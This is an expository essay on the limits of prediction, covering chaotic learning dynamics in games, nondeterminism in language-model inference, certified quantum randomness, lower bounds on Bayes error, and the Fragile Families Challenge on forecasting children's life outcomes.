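When several systems learn at once, each one's behaviour changes what the others learn. Theorists often study a rule called multiplicative weights, in which each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and chooses actions with higher totals more often. Cheung and Piliouras proved that this rule is chaotic in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the coin game with heads and tails, for example, tiny uncertainties about the players' totals grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is at most proportional to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the step size, so halving the step size quadruples the bound. Yet each player's average behaviour over time approaches the equilibrium, which is equal shares of heads and tails.

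Two further theorems concern the continuous-time version of this rule. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that it can approximate almost any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired in a game designed for that purpose. Their example reproduces the Lorenz system, the simplified weather model that made the butterfly effect famous. The players still have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do at least as well on average as with any single fixed action. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved that whether such learning gets close to an equilibrium is undecidable in general. They left open whether the same holds for the step-by-step rule that computers run.

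Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, examine a case in which a short calculation shows why averages can remain predictable. Suppose drivers choose between two routes every day, and the delay on each is proportional to its traffic. If a share *x* takes the first route today, tomorrow's share is

*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) *e*^(*a*(*x* − *b*))).

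Here *b* is the share at which both routes are equally slow, and *a* increases with the number of drivers and how strongly they react. For some values of *a* and *b*, the daily share is chaotic. But if *y* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the rule becomes *y*′ = *y* − *a*(*x* − *b*), and adding up *n* days gives

average share = *b* + (*y*₀ − *yₙ*)/(*an*).

Drivers leave a route when it is crowded and return when it is empty, so *y* stays within fixed limits. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and the average share approaches *b* for any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

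Other averages can differ from their equilibrium values. If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is about 8.47, the share ends up alternating between 30% and 70%. The average share is still 50%, but the average delay per driver is 16% higher than if the traffic split evenly every day. Bielawski and colleagues show how to calculate such averages, even in chaotic cases, from the distribution of how often the system visits each state. The long-run pattern can also depend on the starting point. With *a* = 26 and *b* = 0.3868, some starting points lead to a cycle of four days and others to a cycle of six.

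How common chaos is among learning systems is an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes mainly from simulations. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) found chaotic learning in complicated two-player games and conjectured that some games cannot be learned by any method. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026), which studies games with many players, reports increasing evidence that chaos is the norm in competitive games.

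### One prompt, eighty answers

After training, a language model's weights stay fixed, and most of the remaining randomness comes from sampling. The software usually draws words with a pseudorandom generator, so someone who knows the generator's starting number, the seed, can repeat the draws. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draws, but the same prompt can still produce different answers.

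Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. These differences are usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later word. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another.

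Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the nondeterminism to servers processing requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software divides up the additions. The paper rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same multiplication on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time.

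To measure the effect, Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds with the standard software.

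The apparent unpredictability was therefore an engineering fault. The server had always been deterministic for someone who knew every request it was handling, but a single user could not see the other requests. The fix lets an investigator replay an answer exactly, but it does not help anyone predict the answer to a new prompt without running the model. Changing one word of the prompt may still change the answer.

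Yuan and colleagues tested how much such differences affect accuracy by running models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points.

| Model | Test | 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24, 30 problems | 9.15 | 0 |
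| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500, 500 problems | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24, 30 problems | 1.92 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500, 500 problems | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek model reasons at length before answering, which gives small differences more time to grow. Accuracy also varies more on smaller tests. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be about 9 percentage points for 30 problems but about 2 for 500. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, also cites experiments in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. For a single run at temperature zero, Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic. Otherwise, they recommend sampling many times and reporting the average with error bars.

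### Randomness with a certificate

Some uses, such as a lottery, need numbers that nobody can predict. No statistical test of a string of bits can prove that nobody knew it in advance, because a copy of an old random string would also pass. Quantum physics offers a way around this, since the outcomes of some measurements are random even to someone who knows everything about the equipment.

One way to certify randomness is a Bell test, which checks whether separated devices give answers more strongly correlated than any prearranged instructions could produce. The test must have no loopholes, which is hard for a customer to ensure when another company controls the devices. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works over the internet with a machine the customer doesn't trust.

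1. The customer uses a small random seed to generate quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer, and sends them to the server.
2. For each circuit, the server must quickly return a string of 56 bits. An honest server runs the circuit, which produces some strings more often than others.
3. The customer uses supercomputers to calculate, for a sample of the circuits, how likely the returned strings were. The score is about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and about 0 for strings unrelated to the circuits.

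The server returned 30,010 strings in an average of 2.15 seconds each. The customer checked 1,522 of them, which scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. In the 2.2 seconds allowed, it could have run only a rough simulation, with a fidelity of about 2% compared with about 30% for the quantum computer. A cheating server could therefore have faked some of the strings but not all. Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of randomness, about 4% of the 1.7 million bits returned.

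This proof assumes that no practical ordinary algorithm can achieve a high score on these circuits, and that the cheating server has limited computing power. It also assumes that for each circuit the server either runs a quantum computer honestly or simulates one. Liu and colleagues leave other ways of cheating to future work.

If a language model used certified random bits to choose its words, someone with its weights and code could not predict which words it would choose, but could still compute the probability of each one.

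## Lower bounds on prediction error from data

Someone who can read a language model's probabilities knows how much its next word depends on chance. Most researchers have only a table of past cases, which records what a forecaster could have known about each case and what then happened. Every predictor they have trained on the table does badly, and they would like to show from the table alone that any other predictor would do badly too.

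If the target is a category, such as whether a job gets finished, the quantity to estimate is the Bayes error, the share of cases that the best possible predictor with the given information gets wrong. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) describes it as the fundamental limit for classification. The best predictor always names the most likely outcome, so if a case has probability *r* of ending in "yes", the predictor is wrong with probability min(*r*, 1 − *r*). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all cases.

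The coding agent finishes 80% of short jobs and 40% of long ones. The best forecast from job length alone is "finished" for short jobs, which is wrong 20% of the time, and "unfinished" for long ones, which is wrong 40% of the time. With equal numbers of short and long jobs, the Bayes error is 30%. It falls to 20% once the company also records whether a job came with written instructions.

Any predictor provides an upper limit on the Bayes error. If a predictor gets 25% of 1,000 fresh test cases wrong, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the best possible error is below 28.9%. A lower limit has to hold for every predictor, so the failure of a few does not establish one.

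It is also not enough to show that each variable is nearly useless by itself, because variables can predict much better together. In an example from *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003), one variable leaves 92% of the variation in the target unexplained and another leaves 79%, but the two together leave only 5%. A third variable predicts the target far better alone than either of the others does, but both pairs that include it predict worse than the pair without it.

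### Estimates without a guarantee

In 1977, the statistician Charles Stone showed that, whatever the data look like, the error of some learning methods on test cases approaches the Bayes error, the lowest possible, as the data grow. But nobody can say in general how much data is enough. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) explain that, for any learning method, the error can approach the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly for some distribution (an assignment of probabilities to the possible cases).

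A more direct method might have avoided this problem, since the Bayes error is a single number and a predictor is a whole rule. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation*, proved that no method does. Let *φₙ* be any estimate of the Bayes error *R*\* from *n* cases, and let *a*₁, *a*₂, … be any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly. Then there is a distribution for which

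E|*φₙ* − *R*\*| ≥ *aₙ* for infinitely many *n*.

For example, no method can guarantee for every distribution that the average error of its estimate will eventually stay below even 1/ln *n*, which is about 7 percentage points for a million cases.

The proof uses simple distributions in which the input is a whole number and the outcome for each number is always 0, always 1 or a fair coin toss. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and two possible worlds. In one, each input has a fixed outcome, chosen in advance by a coin toss, so the Bayes error is zero. In the other, a new coin toss decides the outcome every time, so the Bayes error is 50%. Samples from the two worlds can differ only when the same input comes up twice, and the chance of that in a sample of 100 cases is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, no analysis of the sample can determine whether the Bayes error is zero or 50%.

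A sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 50 repeats, which is enough, but with a trillion possible inputs a sample of that size would almost certainly contain none. The theorem combines such difficulties in a single distribution, whose increasingly rare inputs make the problem recur as the sample grows. Devroye and Schäfer's paper extends the result to squared error and concludes that confidence limits for the best possible error require assumptions about the distribution.

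### What a sample can certify

The theorem on estimates leaves open whether data can guarantee that the best possible error is above zero, even without an accurate estimate of it. Müller and colleagues examine when data can provide this guarantee. They call a lower bound for a class of predictors valid if, for every distribution, it exceeds the class's best achievable error with probability at most *α*.

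Validity alone is easy to achieve. A procedure could ignore the data, report zero most of the time, and report a huge error with probability *α*. A useful procedure has to report a positive number more often than that when the class really does contain no perfect predictor. Let *n* be the number of cases in the sample, and *N* the number of cases that some member of the class can always fit perfectly. Müller and colleagues prove that, for any valid lower bound,

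P(bound > 0) ≤ *α* + *n*²/(2*N*).

Suppose the sample has *n* = 2,121 cases, the number of families in the training data of the Fragile Families Challenge. Let the class be neural networks large enough to fit any *N* = 1 billion cases, and let *α* be 0.05. Then *n*² is about 4.5 million, *n*²/(2*N*) is about 0.002, and the bound is positive with probability at most 0.052. The procedure could already raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so the data add almost nothing. This holds even if the target is pure noise and every network in the class fails on new cases.

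The proof needs only a few steps.

1. Draw *N* cases from the real distribution and put them in an urn. Some predictor in the class fits all of them.
2. Imagine a world that consists only of the urn, in which each new case is a random draw that then goes back. The class's best error in this world is zero, so a valid procedure given *n* such draws reports a positive bound with probability at most *α*.
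3. Now draw *n* cases without putting any back. This makes a difference only if the earlier method would have drawn some case twice, which has probability at most *n*²/(2*N*).
4. But *n* different cases from an urn of *N* real ones are simply an ordinary sample of *n* real cases. On real data, the procedure therefore reports a positive bound with probability at most *α* + *n*²/(2*N*).

Repeated inputs matter here for the same reason as in the two worlds with a million inputs. If a class includes every possible program and no input comes up twice, *N* has no limit, because for any table of cases, some program stores it. The probability is then at most *α* for samples of any size. So a table without repeated inputs can't by itself show that no program can predict the target.

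The theorem also applies when the class can fit the cases only with some error. For example, if the class can always fit *N* cases with an error of 5%, a valid procedure can report a lower bound above 5% with probability at most *α* + *n*²/(2*N*).

How much a sample can certify depends on the class's capacity to fit data.

| Cases the class can fit perfectly | Can *n* cases certify an error above zero? |
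|---|---|
| Fewer than *n* | Yes, always |
| Between *n* and roughly *n*² | For some classes |
| Far more than *n*² | No, apart from false alarms |

If no rule in the class can fit the sample, the remaining error is evidence that every rule in the class will also make errors on new cases. Suppose every rule gets at least 20% of the 2,121 cases wrong. A formula from Müller and colleagues gives 95% confidence that even the best rule in the class will get at least 17.6% of new cases wrong. This bound requires 20% to be the lowest error that any rule in the class could reach on the sample, and a training procedure that stops at 20% may have missed a better rule.

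Two examples show why the middle row has no general answer. One is the class of functions that take at most *m* different values, such as decision trees with *m* final branches. With 2,121 cases, a positive bound is possible for *m* up to about 600,000, although such functions can fit the sample perfectly. As in the birthday problem, when 2,121 cases fall into 600,000 groups, two of them very probably share a group, and the function has to give both the same forecast. If the outcomes are measurements that never coincide exactly, at least one of those forecasts is wrong. But the certified error may be tiny, because the two outcomes could be very close together.

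Linear rules behave differently. A linear rule with *d* inputs can fit *d* cases, and if the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, the probability of a positive bound is at most

*α* + ½√(*n*/(*d* − *n* − 1)).

For 2,121 cases and a million inputs, this is about 0.073. The general formula would give no limit here because *n*²/(2*N*) is greater than 1. Linear rules with many more inputs than cases are therefore almost impossible to rule out, even though their capacity is well below *n*².

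### Assuming more about the data

These results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution, so they may not apply if we make an assumption about the distribution. One natural assumption is that similar cases have similar probabilities of "yes". If two cases have the same probability *r*, and we write the outcomes as 1 and 0, the squared difference between them averages 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is twice the irreducible squared error. Devroye and colleagues therefore pair each case with a close neighbour and average half the squared differences between their outcomes. They prove a rate of convergence for this estimate when the expected outcome changes smoothly with the inputs.

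The rate gets much worse with more inputs. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many cases with three or four inputs, but about 1,000 times as many with 20. Cases with more inputs can differ in more ways, so close neighbours are harder to find.

Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, show how to estimate how well the best linear rule would do, using too little data to find the rule itself. Finding the rule takes a number of cases proportional to the number of inputs, *d*. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, estimating how much of the variation the rule would explain takes only a number proportional to √*d*.

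The simplest version compares pairs. Suppose a researcher has 20,000 genetic measurements for each patient, and the outcome *y* is a weighted sum of the measurements *x* plus noise, with weights *β*. Multiplying every measurement of one patient by that patient's outcome gives a list of 20,000 numbers. On average the list equals *β*, but for a single patient it is almost all noise. The researcher then takes the lists of two patients, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The noise in the two lists is independent, so the average is

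E[(*yᵢxᵢ*) · (*yⱼxⱼ*)] = *β* · *β*,

which is exactly the variance that the best linear rule explains. Two thousand patients form about two million pairs. If the genes carried no signal, averaging over these pairs would typically give an answer within about 10 percentage points of zero. Learning the 20,000 weights themselves would take something like 20,000 patients.

Kong and Valiant suggest that a data seller could provide a small sample, large enough to show that the full dataset would be useful but too small to be useful itself. The same calculation can also show that collecting more cases would not make linear prediction accurate. It does not rule out accurate prediction by nonlinear rules. For example, the XOR of two coin tosses would appear as pure noise in this calculation, although a nonlinear rule can predict it exactly from the tosses.

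The assumptions are also essential. If the researcher doesn't know how the inputs are correlated, the method needs more data, with close to *d* cases for an accurate estimate. Without any restriction on the correlations or the weights, no method can reliably distinguish a perfect linear relationship from pure noise until the number of cases reaches some fixed fraction of *d*. Kong and Valiant's version for yes-or-no targets assumes a particular statistical model in which both answers are equally common, so it doesn't cover rare failures such as a deleted database.

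### Labels that carry uncertainty

An ordinary label records which outcome occurred, while a soft label gives the probability of each outcome. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error from soft labels by averaging min(*cᵢ*, 1 − *cᵢ*) over the cases, where *cᵢ* is the probability of "yes" in case *i*.

With 1,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. This holds however many possible inputs there are, and the researcher doesn't need to see the inputs. A hospital could estimate the limit for a diagnosis from its doctors' stated confidence without storing any patient records. This works because a single soft label of 50% shows that the answer is as random as a coin toss, whereas with ordinary labels the researcher has to see the same case more than once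 to tell whether its answer varies.

A common way to get these probabilities is to ask many people to label the same image and use the proportions of their answers. Suppose an image is equally likely to be labelled "cat" or "dog". Two labellers will agree half the time, which makes the image look certain, so its estimated error averages 25% instead of 50%. With ten labellers the average is 38%, and with 50 it is 44%. This noise makes the estimate too low on average, so it is less worrying for someone who wants a lower bound. Ishida and colleagues remove the bias when they also know which answer is more likely for each image.

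A mismatch between two sets of labels can make the estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve, too high. Ishida and colleagues turned the CIFAR-10 photographs into yes-or-no tasks, such as telling animals from artifacts, and estimated the Bayes error from a version in which about 50 people had labelled each test image. The image classifier ViT had an error below that estimate. They suspected that ViT had benefited from test images in its training data, but its error was also below the estimate on a new test set.

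The likely explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the photographs, and people then checked those labels. The 50 labellers saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so they were less certain. The minimum error estimated from their uncertainty applies to predicting a labeller's answer, but ViT was scored on the original labels. When Ishida and colleagues scored it against answers drawn from the 50 labellers, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

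When the labels match the target, the estimate can separate avoidable error from unavoidable error, which a low score alone can't do. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of 3.48% for sorting small greyscale pictures of clothing into two groups. A standard network had an error of 3.85%, so better methods could reduce it by only about 0.4 percentage points.

They also applied the method to the acceptance of papers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They converted the reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance and assumed that the conference decides at random with those probabilities. The estimated Bayes error was between 6.8% and 9.6% in each year from 2017 to 2023. This is a lower bound on the error of a forecaster who knows only the scores. A forecaster who has also read the reviewers' discussion might do better.

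### From missing information to errors

Entropy, measured in bits, is another measure of how uncertain an outcome is. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster has the available information. Fano's inequality uses conditional entropy to calculate a minimum error rate.

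Suppose a model sends each customer message to one of four departments, and the forecaster's information leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which one. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster's guess is wrong. A colleague with the same information who knows the guess could learn the true department in two stages. Learning whether the guess was right takes *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average. If it was wrong, learning which of the other three departments is correct takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Together these must cover the 1.5 bits that were missing:

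*h*(*p*) + *p* log₂ 3 ≥ 1.5.

The smallest *p* that satisfies this is about 0.35, so every forecaster with this information is wrong at least 35% of the time. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* uses a simpler form of the inequality that replaces *h*(*p*) with its maximum of 1 bit, which gives a weaker lower bound of (1.5 − 1)/2, or 25%. The true minimum error may be higher than 35%. If the departments always have probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and 0, the entropy is again 1.5 bits, but the best guess is wrong half the time.

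A related inequality is useful when the information reduces the entropy only slightly. If the reduction is *F* nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the information can raise the share of correct forecasts above the baseline by at most √(*F*/2). *Forecastability* calculates *F* for an artificial monthly series with a yearly pattern, for a forecaster who knows only the current month's value. *F* is 0.14 one month ahead, about 0.0004 six months ahead and 0.49 twelve months ahead. So at six months, no method that uses only the current value can forecast any yes-or-no fact about the series more than 1.4 percentage points better than the baseline. At twelve months the inequality allows large improvements, so a proof of failure at one horizon doesn't necessarily apply to longer ones.

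Conditional entropy is difficult to find. On the logarithmic scale that Xu and colleagues use, a predictor's average penalty is never lower than the conditional entropy, so testing a predictor gives an upper limit on the entropy, but Fano's inequality needs a lower limit. Estimating entropy from a table of cases has the same problem as estimating the Bayes error. *Forecastability* recommends its method mainly for series of at least 200 observations, with no more than three past values as inputs.

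A language model is an exception for anyone with white-box access, because they can calculate the entropy of its next word exactly and apply the inequality. But they don't need the inequality, because the best possible accuracy equals the highest probability the model assigns to any next word.

### Running the system twice

A user with only black-box access can't read the system's output probabilities, but can give it the same prompt twice. The rate at which the two answers agree limits how accurate any predictor that knows only the prompt can be.

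Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the system answers *y* to a particular prompt. Two independent runs agree with probability

*c* = Σ *p*(*y*)²,

since both have to give the same *y*. The best predictor names the most likely answer and is right with probability *p*max. The sum includes *p*max² and no negative terms, so *p*max² ≤ *c*, and therefore

*p*max ≤ √*c*.

If two runs agree 49% of the time, no predictor is right more than 70% of the time. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because the average of square roots is never greater than the square root of the average.

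A forecast that repeats the answer from one run will be right about the next with probability *c*, so the best possible accuracy is at least *c*. It therefore lies between 49% and 70%. If there are only two possible answers, two runs agree at least half the time by chance, and a similar calculation gives a tighter upper limit of ½(1 + √(2*c* − 1)).

| Two runs agree | Highest possible accuracy, any number of answers | Highest possible accuracy, two answers |
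|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | cannot occur |
| 49% | 70% | cannot occur |
| 58% | 76% | 70% |
| 82% | 91% | 90% |
| 98% | 99% | 99% |

This limit holds without any assumption about the distribution of prompts or how answers depend on them. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 prompts at random from those the system will face, runs each one twice, and finds that 490 of the pairs of answers agree. With 95% confidence, the true rate of agreement is below 52.9%, so no predictor can be right more than 72.7% of the time. Müller and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this limit, because no function of the prompt can match two different answers to the same prompt, so even a class that contains every possible function fails to fit the data.

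The two runs must be independent, and the system must not change between them. If an agent remembers its earlier answer and avoids repeating itself, the runs will agree too rarely, and the agent will seem less predictable than it is. A hidden condition that affects both runs in the same way can only increase agreement, which makes the lower bound weaker but still correct.

Each prediction target has its own limit. Two runs of the refund agent might produce the same wording only 1% of the time, in which case no forecast of the exact wording could be right more than 10% of the time. The same two runs might still reach the same decision on whether to approve the refund 98% of the time. The best forecast of that decision would then be right between 98% and 99% of the time.

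A high rate of agreement doesn't mean that a forecaster can predict the system that accurately without running it. The shop's pseudorandom function has a 100% rate of agreement, yet a fraudster without the key can only guess its output.

Some events, such as a childhood, cannot be rerun. An agent's work on a particular afternoon can't be rerun either if its files and the websites it used have since changed. A researcher might instead look for two cases with identical records, but when each record has thousands of variables, there usually are none.

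When a case has no exact repeat, its nearest neighbour, the most similar past case, can be used instead. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, the error of a rule that copies the neighbour's outcome gives a lower limit on the Bayes error. If copying is wrong 18% of the time on a yes-or-no target, the Bayes error is at least 10%. This matches the table's entry for 82% agreement, because with unlimited data the neighbour is practically a second run. With limited data, the neighbour may differ in ways that matter, which makes copying fail more often and can push the calculated limit above the true Bayes error.

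Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods of estimating the Bayes error from ordinary labels in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*. They didn't know the true Bayes error of any of their six datasets, so they replaced some of the labels at random, which raises it by an amount they could calculate. For CIFAR-10, the best classifier known had an error of 0.5%, so the Bayes error had to lie between 0 and 0.5%. After they replaced half the labels, it had to lie between 45% and 45.25%, and a good estimator should have given a value in that range. Methods based on nearest neighbours gave the best lower limits, but no method was best at both lower and upper limits. All the methods needed the images or texts in a form that made similar cases easier to recognise, and finding such a form is a large part of learning to predict.

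The measured agreement between repeated runs of a system depends on what stays the same between them. The limit of 70% applies to a predictor who knows only the prompt. If the predictor also knows the random seed, and the software performs its additions in a fixed order, the fair test is to run each prompt twice with the same seed. The two answers always agree, so *c* is 1, and the limit rises to 100%, which an exact copy of the system can reach.

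## What a failed prediction contest shows

Researchers can give many teams the same records of childhoods and see whether any team forecasts what happened next. The best-known contest of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, left Recht unsure whether teenagers' lives are unpredictable or the data were inadequate. The records alone can't settle this, because Müller and colleagues' theorem implies that a sample of this size cannot rule out every flexible predictor. The contest's value as evidence therefore depends on how likely the teams were to find a good predictor if one existed.

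### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the contest. The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Many of the parents were unmarried. At the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, researchers interviewed parents, and later also teachers and the children. They also visited homes to give tests and take measurements. When the contest began, the study's staff had collected the answers from age 15 but not yet released them, so the organisers could keep some of them secret.

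The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's average school grade, the child's grit (self-reported perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. For half the families (2,121), the teams also received the outcomes as training data. The organisers used the outcomes of another 530 families to score submissions on a public leaderboard, and kept those of the remaining 1,591 hidden until the end. They received 457 applications, and 160 teams made valid submissions.

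The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale from 0 (no better than predicting the training average) to 1 (perfect). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports best scores of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.2 means that the squared error is 20% lower than it would be from predicting the training average, which makes the typical error only about 11% smaller.

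The organisers also tried a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age 9. The best submissions were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many were less accurate.

For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and combining submissions hardly helped. All the teams predicted most families well and missed the same few, typically those whose children had unusually high or low grades. This agreement is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it seems. Forecasters with little useful information minimise squared error by staying near the average, so they will agree and miss the extremes. That would happen if grades were unpredictable,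 but also if every team had overlooked the same pattern.

### Five explanations for the low scores

| Explanation | Type of error | What could improve the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak methods | Learning error | A better method with the same data |
| Too few families | Learning error | More families |
| Missing variables | Irreducible with these variables | New questions |
| Poor measures | Irreducible with these variables | More precise questions |
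| Chance, including events after age 9 | Irreducible with these variables | At best, a later survey |

The contest provides the most evidence about methods. Matthew Salganik, who led it, told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that if he had failed alone, people could have blamed his skills or choice of technique. Because so many teams took part, he was fairly sure that someone had tried any method a critic might suggest. Garip adds in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* that if the teams had worked separately, most of their failures would probably never have been published.

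But messy data may have held all the teams back. The survey used different codes for different kinds of missing answer, for example, and social scientists usually dealt with such problems one variable at a time. A team that wanted to use all 13,000 variables had to clean all of them, which Salganik said was really hard. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) largely removed this problem in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They spent hundreds of hours on software that cleans the variables using machine-readable descriptions, which did not exist during the contest, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Their models scored about as well as the contest's winners, so messy data is probably not the main reason the predictions were poor, at least for standard methods.

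The small number of families is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the failure. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who reduces the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and lets them interact only in pairs. A model would still have to learn 500,500 numbers from 2,121 cases. Salganik said he did not know how much data from more families would help.

He was more doubtful that adding variables would help, because going from four to 13,000 had helped so little. That argument is weak, because the small gain might mean either that the extra variables contain little information or that 2,121 families are too few to learn which ones matter. It also doesn't rule out that a single very informative question was missing from the survey.

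*Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, attributes the low scores to rare, noisy outcomes and to the long gap between the data and the outcomes, during which many chance events go unrecorded. Both explanations are reasonable, but the scores alone cannot confirm them.

### Forty families

Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. They concentrated on children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, but also included some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

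One of the children, referred to as Bella, had parents who had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held stable jobs. Her mother remembered a friendly child who went to school and played. Bella's father died after the age-9 survey, so his death could not have been recorded in any of the 12,942 variables. By 15 she was getting into fights at school and struggling in class, and she eventually dropped out.

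Three other children show how far the forecasts could miss. Grades run from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave her and her mother a lot of support |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She fought with her mother, who sometimes threw her out, but the survey's lowest answer was "not very close" |

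Lundberg and colleagues distinguish three sources of irreducible error. Some events happen after the last survey, as with Bella and Charles. The survey also omits some existing facts, such as Lola's support network, and records others too coarsely, such as Hennessey's relationship with her mother.

The interviews show that each source of error exists, but not how much of the error it causes. People can find a plausible reason for almost any grade once they know it, and other children with equally helpful neighbours may have had ordinary grades. To check, researchers would need to ask every family the same new questions and see whether the forecasts improved. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of questions that they thought would help much. Asking about everything that mattered to somebody would add many variables, and learning how to use them would require data from more families.

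### Irreducible with which data?

Yan and Rahal published their objection to the word "irreducible" in *Nature Computational Science* in March 2025, and used this study as one of their examples. Charles's case illustrates their point, because nobody could have predicted his bad term from a survey at age 9, but someone who visited the house that autumn might well have.

They divide the reducible part of a forecast's error into three sources: the method may not capture the true relationship, the outcome may be badly measured, and the variables may be badly measured or missing. Only the error left after removing all three is due to chance. They also expect accuracy to improve in jumps as new kinds of information become available, so it may rise again even after a long plateau. And they worry that people who believe an outcome is unpredictable will rule out policies that rely on better forecasts.

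Lundberg and colleagues also accept that changing the task can reduce this error, so the two papers disagree more about the word than about the facts.

Young's example of an uncertainty that more training data cannot remove shows why the source of new data matters. In a simplified version, a hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. In the city, every outcome is a fair coin toss regardless of the switch. In the countryside, the outcome is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. All the training data come from the city. A million more city records would leave a forecast for the countryside at 50%, but a single rural record would make it certain. If one record in 1,000 were rural, a forecaster would need about 1,000 records to learn the switch's position.

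In a contest, a graph of error against sample size can therefore go flat even though a different kind of data would still help. Young also warns that a flat graph doesn't prove that more of the same data is useless, since very slow progress looks flat too.

### Later attempts

Cantrell and colleagues used the same cohort and the same period, from birth to age 9, but predicted 484 outcomes instead of six at age 15.

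| Outcome at age 15 | Score |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents are married to each other | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median for outcomes about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Median for outcomes about the child only | 0.02 |
| Median for all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

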